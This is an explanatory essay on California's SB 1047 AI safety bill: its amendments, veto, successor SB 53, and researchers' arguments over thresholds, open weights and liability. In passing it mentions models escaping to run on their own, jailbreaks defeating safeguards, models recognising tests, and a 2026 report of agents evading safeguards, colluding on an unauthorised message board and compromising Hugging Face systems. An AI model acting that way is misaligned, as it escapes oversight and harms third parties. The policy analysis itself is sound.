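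The new rule on derivative models was more popular. If a company fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of the computing used in its original training, the result no longer counted as a derivative and the original developer was no longer responsible for it. Greenblatt had proposed this figure, and Mowshowitz, who had suggested something similar, called the change "The Big Fix". Greenblatt had also wanted a limit on spending, because a company could transform a model with little computing by buying expensive data. Wiener adopted only the limit on computing.

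Open-source developers had feared that they would need to be able to shut down copies of their models on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill to say explicitly that they would not. Mowshowitz thought this had always been the intention, but pointed out that the change exempted the very models that nobody could shut down if they turned out to be dangerous.

Wiener also made the exemption easier to claim. Developers now had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one, and the bill specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. In judging whether a model made a harm easier to cause, they could assume that people already had access to exempt models, so the baseline would rise as those models improved. Mowshowitz welcomed both changes. He thought it would have become absurd to compare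 new models with a world that had no covered models.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that some supporters of regulation thought the narrower scope had watered the bill down. Wiener called it a "work in progress".

### The committee's amendments of 18 June

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) was sympathetic to the bill and called its requirements "not onerous". The committee's amendments made the bill stricter in several ways. The largest change abolished the limited duty exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety protocol before training and assess the model's risks before release.

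One of the committee's two reasons was a complaint by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, about a "perpetual catch-22". The Chamber argued that a developer could not know whether a model was safe without training it, yet could not train it until it had determined that it was safe. The Chamber misread the bill. A developer that could not claim the exemption in advance could still train the model under a safety protocol, test it, and claim the exemption afterwards. The early exemption depended on comparison with existing models and required no test of the new one.

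The committee's other reason was that the bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. Greenblatt replied in a later comment that the change would probably make compliance notably more expensive without improving safety. He doubted that the first models above 10^26 FLOP would have hazardous capabilities. Companies behind the frontier could also no longer avoid the paperwork by pointing to a stronger model that was already exempt. He still thought the bill was probably good, but he was less certain than before.

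Greenblatt was right about the drawback of abolishing the exemption, but there was also a safety argument for it. Developers decided for themselves whether they qualified, and he had worried that some might claim the exemption after testing their models badly. Abolishing it removed that temptation. It also made Wiener's $100 million condition more important, because companies that trained smaller models above 10^26 FLOP now had no other way to be exempt.

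The committee also replaced Wiener's 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP would become the developer of a new covered model. For example, if the original model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and a second company fine-tuned it with 4 × 10^25, or 20 percent as much, the result would no longer count as a derivative, as it had under Wiener's rule. It would be a new covered model, and the second company would take on all of a developer's duties.

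The two limits are equal for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. For larger models, the committee's rule transferred responsibility after less fine-tuning. If the original model used 10^27 FLOP, fine-tuning with 3 percent of that computing would have been enough. The rule also weakened Wiener's promise to smaller companies, because the $100 million condition did not apply to the fine-tuning itself, and 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $21 million at Clark's lower price.

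The committee doubted that any such threshold was in the right place. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens, could start to change a model's behaviour. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A small amount of fine-tuning might therefore make a safe model dangerous while the original developer was still responsible for it.

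Partly for this reason, the committee wanted the Frontier Model Division to update both FLOP thresholds by regulation from 2027, under a new board with members from industry, academia and the open-source community. Only the Legislature could change the $100 million threshold. The committee acknowledged that this might become a problem if 10^26 FLOP got cheaper and models trained with that much compute proved dangerous, which was close to Mowshowitz's objection.

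From 2028, developers would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model. The committee replaced the instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a clear prohibition, after checking a dictionary and worrying that "refrain" only meant developers had to try their best. It deleted the matching instruction not to start training. It also required developers to consider NIST's guidance rather than implement it, so AISI would have had less influence in California than under the Senate's version.

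### August, the veto and SB 53

Wiener amended the bill again in August, mostly in the developers' favour. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and companies that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model had no duties. But developers also had to publish their safety protocols, and the first compulsory audits moved up from 2028 to 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and Foley & Lardner (2024) noted his concerns about which models it covered. Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far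 and for not going far enough, and had not raised his objections while there was time to fix them (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Newsom then set up an expert working group, whose recommendations Wiener used for a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025. It makes large AI companies publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *What They Are Saying*). The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations, but the law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes.

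## What did alignment researchers argue for and against SB 1047?

Most alignment researchers who wrote about SB 1047 in the spring of 2024 supported it, though usually with reservations. Most of the opposition came from policy analysts, investors and open-source developers. Some of the disagreements were about what the bill said, and careful reading could settle them. The rest were about how dangerous AI would soon become and how sensibly California would enforce the law.

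### The case for the bill

Greenblatt spent about four hours reading and writing about the bill, and said what would change his mind about it. He called it "pretty good and reasonable", provided that someone fixed the definition of a derivative model, which Wiener did in June.

His support depended first on the limited duty exemption. He assumed that a developer who competently tested a harmless model could easily claim it. He would oppose the bill if the state successfully challenged exemptions even for models like GPT-4, whose dangers he thought testers could rule out fairly well. He thought people on both sides should want better tests, since regulation is less burdensome when harmless models are easy to clear. After the Assembly committee removed the exemption, he thought developers could still argue that a model was too weak to be dangerous.

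He also assumed that AI able to do professional work cheaply would bring a substantial risk of catastrophe unless people took potentially costly precautions. Beyond that, he needed at least one of four claims to be true:

- Developers had a real chance of building badly misaligned systems by accident.
- Powerful AI would make some catastrophic attacks much easier than defending against them.
- AI was reasonably likely to make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, which would carry dangers of its own.
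- Without such regulation, Western democracies would lose a lot of power relative to their adversaries.

Finally, he assumed that the bill would not make Western AI companies much less competitive, except where the risk justified expensive safeguards. Someone who accepts the risk of catastrophe will probably also accept one of the four claims, but however well Wiener drafted the bill, there is little reason to want it without believing in that risk.

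The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm sponsored the bill, made a milder public case. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in the February announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office that California should adopt the industry's best practices against the most severe risks while keeping AI accessible to academics and startups. But the center's director, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, put the chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years at 80 percent, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Critics thought Hendrycks's estimate explained the bill better than Calvin's reasons did. However, someone who put the risk at 2 percent could still want companies to test models that cost $100 million to train.

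Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also endorsed the bill in the February announcement. Hinton called it "a very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio said that sufficiently capable systems could threaten public safety and that developers should test them. Both commented on the first draft, and neither discussed details such as the threshold for harm. By September the sponsors counted more than 70 academics and 120 employees of frontier AI companies among the bill's supporters, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

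### Dean Ball's criticisms and Mowshowitz's replies

The policy analyst Dean Ball published the first widely read attack on SB 1047, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, in Hyperdimensional. Mowshowitz replied in February and again in May, when he went through every objection he could find. Both men were commentators rather than alignment researchers, but their exchange covered most of the issues that researchers later argued about.

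| Ball's criticism | Mowshowitz's reply | Basis of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The bill would in effect outlaw new open models | It covered no existing open model | The text for existing models, a forecast for later ones |
| Developers must establish safety before training | They could train under a safety protocol and test afterwards | The text |
| A developer who is wrong about a model's safety commits a felony | Perjury requires a deliberate lie, and prosecutions are rare | The text for the first part, a prediction about enforcement for the second |
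| Writing a phishing email might count as a hazardous capability | The bill covered only very large harms that would be much harder to cause without such a model | The text, though courts would have to interpret it |
| Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool won't be misused | The bill asked for reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee | A prediction about how courts would read "reasonable" |

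The bill's text clearly supported Mowshowitz on perjury. His point that prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases was weaker. One of his readers rightly objected that a government can use a seldom-enforced law against people it dislikes, though the prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer had knowingly lied.

To illustrate his worry about phishing, Ball had GPT-4 write an email in which a wastewater plant's IT director asks employees to reset their passwords. A hacker could then add a malicious link. Nearly all phishing caused far less damage than the bill's $500 million threshold, but the example showed a limit of safeguards that rely on refusing bad requests, because Ball's request looked innocent.

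In April Dean Ball asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes (Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024)). One of Mowshowitz's readers made a similar point about chainsaws, whose makers don't have to show that customers will use them safely. Another replied that the law forbids selling bazookas for that reason, and that only evidence could show whether a given AI model was more like a chainsaw or a bazooka. This seems right, and it is a reason to require tests, though not to assume that any particular model will fail them.

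After the August amendments, Ball accepted in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is amended* that if AI became dangerous enough, something like SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with it. He did not think AI was that dangerous yet, and he wanted policy to respond to known facts rather than guesses about a new technology. But a law passed after the first dangerous open model is released cannot recall that model. Supporters thought this justified acting early, while Ball thought anyone who wanted to change the rules that had made open software succeed should first prove the need.

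### Would the bill have banned open weights?

Ball's claim that the bill would outlaw new open models was too strong. Mowshowitz pointed out that the bill would impose obligations on only a few open-model developers, such as Meta and perhaps Mistral, a French AI company. Even they could release any model that lacked hazardous capabilities.

More careful critics, including Understanding AI, made the narrower claim that the bill could discourage companies from releasing large open models. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a group of policy organisations conceded that the bill banned no existing open model, but called it a gradual "phasing out" of open models near the frontier. They added that researchers rely on open weights to study how models work and how to make them safer.

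Mowshowitz largely accepted this. He knew of no way to make open weights safe, so if open models kept improving, the bill might limit how capable they could legally become, while companies that kept their weights private could continue under safeguards. He considered this an acceptable result of applying the same safety standard to everyone. Greenblatt also thought the restriction reasonable but was less sure, since the benefits of an open model might sometimes outweigh the danger.

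A harder problem was that the bill made developers responsible for what other people might do to their models. One critic imagined a developer who left all chemistry out of a model's training data, and somebody else who then fine-tuned the model on chemical weapons manuals. He compared holding the developer responsible to banning the sale of blank books. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison fails if the fine-tuning is cheap, because the developer has then done most of the work of building the weapons assistant, whereas most of the work of a book is in writing it. But he agreed that the bill should take into account whether the fine-tuned model helped more than the manuals alone.

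Charles Foster, another critic, described a problem that a limit on fine-tuning would not solve. One developer releases a safe model, a second releases a dangerous one, and a third person cheaply combines them. The first developer has done nothing wrong, but their model is part of the result. Mowshowitz proposed comparing each model with what people could already do using models known to be safe. Wiener adopted a version of this in his June amendments.

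Both sides expected the bill to restrict open models only if those models became dangerous. They disagreed about how soon that would happen and how many harmless models cautious lawyers would stop companies from releasing before then.

### Was the threshold for harm too low?

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that $500 million was a tiny sum for a technology used throughout the economy. The FBI had put losses from internet crime in 2023 at about $12.5 billion. If 5 percent of criminals used the best open model, it would be involved in $625 million of crime even if it made none of that crime worse. Pope thought the bill might then ban any open model that improved on the best one available.

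Mowshowitz replied that the bill counted $500 million of damage only when it came from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting autonomously in a criminal way. He argued that the bill's catch-all category, harms of "comparable severity", could not include everything costing that much, because those conditions would then be pointless. He was probably right, since courts often reason this way. But the bill did not define severity, and he recommended adding words to exclude scattered harms from a generally useful model.

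John Pressman proposed a cost-benefit test instead. He argued that criminals will get some share of the benefits of any general technology, so a fixed limit on harm eventually becomes a limit on how much people can use it. Mowshowitz thought this argument had merit, but worried that a regulator who weighed costs and benefits after release would be arbitrary and would act too late for models with open weights. He thought a test before release might work if it was fast and reliable.

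Greenblatt objected to the threshold for a different reason. He thought regulation should mostly be about disasters such as the deaths of more than 100 million people or an AI takeover, and he feared that the bill would restrict useful open models too early. He offered a rough draft of a higher bar. A model would have a hazardous capability if there was more than a 10 percent chance that it could do one of these things:

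- copy itself and survive on its own, for instance by earning over $1 billion in total and acquiring computers to run on, as long as nobody mounted a campaign to stop it
- make skilled teams of hackers more than twice as effective
- speed up AI research and development more than twofold
- make swinging an American election much cheaper, for example a fifth of the cost per vote
- enable fewer than 20 committed people, about as able as typical recent graduates of a good American university, to kill more than a million people in one incident

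Greenblatt's list differed from the bill's in content as well as scale. It included speeding up AI research, which the bill left out because it harms nobody directly. Greenblatt was most worried about AI systems acting against human control, and faster research could bring those systems sooner. He worried less about people misusing models that companies kept on their own servers. He expected small disasters to come first, such as a failed biological attack that killed the attacker and a dozen others, and thought governments and companies could respond to those.

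The draft would also have been harder to enforce, because a court can more easily decide whether damage reached $500 million than whether a model has doubled the speed of research. Greenblatt knew the list had problems, and was more confident that the bar should be raised than that his version was right.

### Could developers rule out dangerous capabilities?

Jessica Taylor, who had worked on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, did not see how any developer could honestly give reasonable assurance. Users could reliably get around a model's safeguards with carefully written prompts, known as jailbreaks, and nobody knew how to prevent this. She thought California would do better to drop the bill or openly ban the training of covered models.

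Mowshowitz advised developers to assume that users would break every safeguard and to test the model without them. If the model was still too weak to do serious harm, jailbreaks would not matter. He believed he could already give reasonable assurance for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini models. This approach works for weak models but, as he admitted, not for strong ones. He thought that if nobody solved jailbreaks, the bill might eventually limit how capable any widely available model could be.

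Others doubted that the tests were good enough to support a law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that regulation of this kind came too early, according to Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*. House Science Committee Democrats later told the speaker of the California Assembly that the necessary standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". Greenblatt had listed some of the same uncertainties, including what would count as a reasonable evaluation.

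Later models partly test his prediction that the first models above 10^26 FLOP would lack hazardous capabilities. Grok-3 passed that threshold in February 2025, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. In GPT-4.5's system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI rated its risk as medium for biological and chemical weapons and low for cyberattacks, which fits the prediction.

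But the margin was small. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, and in February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Neither company had proved that its model could do the harm in question, but under the Senate's version of SB 1047 that doubt alone would have ruled out an exemption. The exemption, which Greenblatt expected to matter a lot, might have stopped helping the leading companies within months of the first models above the threshold.

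By 2026 the evidence also included actual incidents. Wiener and two other state lawmakers called for a pact to pace AI development after reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models (Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). SB 1047 would have counted autonomous criminal conduct only if it did at least $500 million of damage, but the reports still undercut Ball's earlier dismissal of references to models acting illegally on their own as "the stuff of science fiction".

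### Was the bill too weak?

Weil (2024), a law professor, made the most developed argument that the bill did too little in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*. Weil supported the bill but objected that developers would be liable only if they failed to take the required precautions. Since nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, a company might follow every rule and still cause a catastrophe. The Attorney General would find it very hard to prove that the company should have used a better method that nobody had yet thought of.

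Weil wanted strict liability, the automatic liability for harm that Wiener had rejected. American courts already apply this rule to unusual activities, such as blasting, that remain very dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. A developer who had to pay for all harm would look for new safety methods instead of following a checklist. Weil thought this would not deter worthwhile innovation, because a model that did more good than harm should still be profitable.

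That last step is doubtful for open weights. Suppose a company could give away a model that would bring users $10 billion in benefits and cause $1 billion of harm. Society would gain, but a company that earns nothing from the model and has to pay for the harm will not release it. Strict liability works best when developers collect much of the value they create, so it would favour companies that sell access to private models.

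Weil also addressed the problem of bankruptcy. A company worth $10 billion cannot lose more than that, whether it causes $20 billion of damage or $1 trillion. He proposed compulsory insurance, with required coverage that rose with a model's dangerous capabilities, which would also give a cautious insurer reason to question risky plans. For risks too large to insure, courts would award heavy punitive damages after smaller accidents that suggested a catastrophe had been likely. He also thought the bill should base its civil penalties on risk rather than training costs, which are easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

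Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* noted that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law, and that the later version of the bill mostly clarified what that duty meant. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan made a similar point to Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*. Mowshowitz thought the bill might protect companies in ordinary lawsuits, since they could point to their compliance. Weil would see that protection as a reason to want more than compliance.

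Alignment researchers and campaigners had the more basic worry that compliance would not make powerful AI safe. Greenblatt said that even good enforcement would not be enough. Mowshowitz had complained in February that the bill focused on specific harms that people could name in advance, while a very capable model might surprise its developers or recognise that they were testing it. The policy researcher Akash Wasil and the campaigner Holly Elmore thought the bill was weak. Mowshowitz still supported it because the government would at least learn what the leading companies were building and how they tested it.

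### Opponents within alignment research

Few alignment researchers publicly opposed the bill between April and June. The clearest examples are Pope, who thought it would block useful models, and Taylor, who thought it demanded something impossible and was a disguised ban. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists Pope among the bill's opponents, but most of the others are trade associations, investors and policy groups, whose objections are weak evidence of what alignment researchers thought.

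EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab that releases open models and studies alignment and interpretability, wrote to Wiener with Mozilla and Hugging Face on 8 August. They said they supported effective regulation of AI and welcomed CalCompute, but they asked for major changes to the bill's structure (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, 2024). They wanted a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", arguing that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also expected startups and academics to pass the computing threshold before long, and wanted the bill to require the state to keep it up to date.

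Some researchers may have disagreed with SB 1047 without saying so publicly. In a Lawfare podcast after the veto, the law professor Kevin Frazier said support for the bill had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community. If he was right, researchers with doubts had a social reason to keep them private, and counting only public opponents would understate the opposition.
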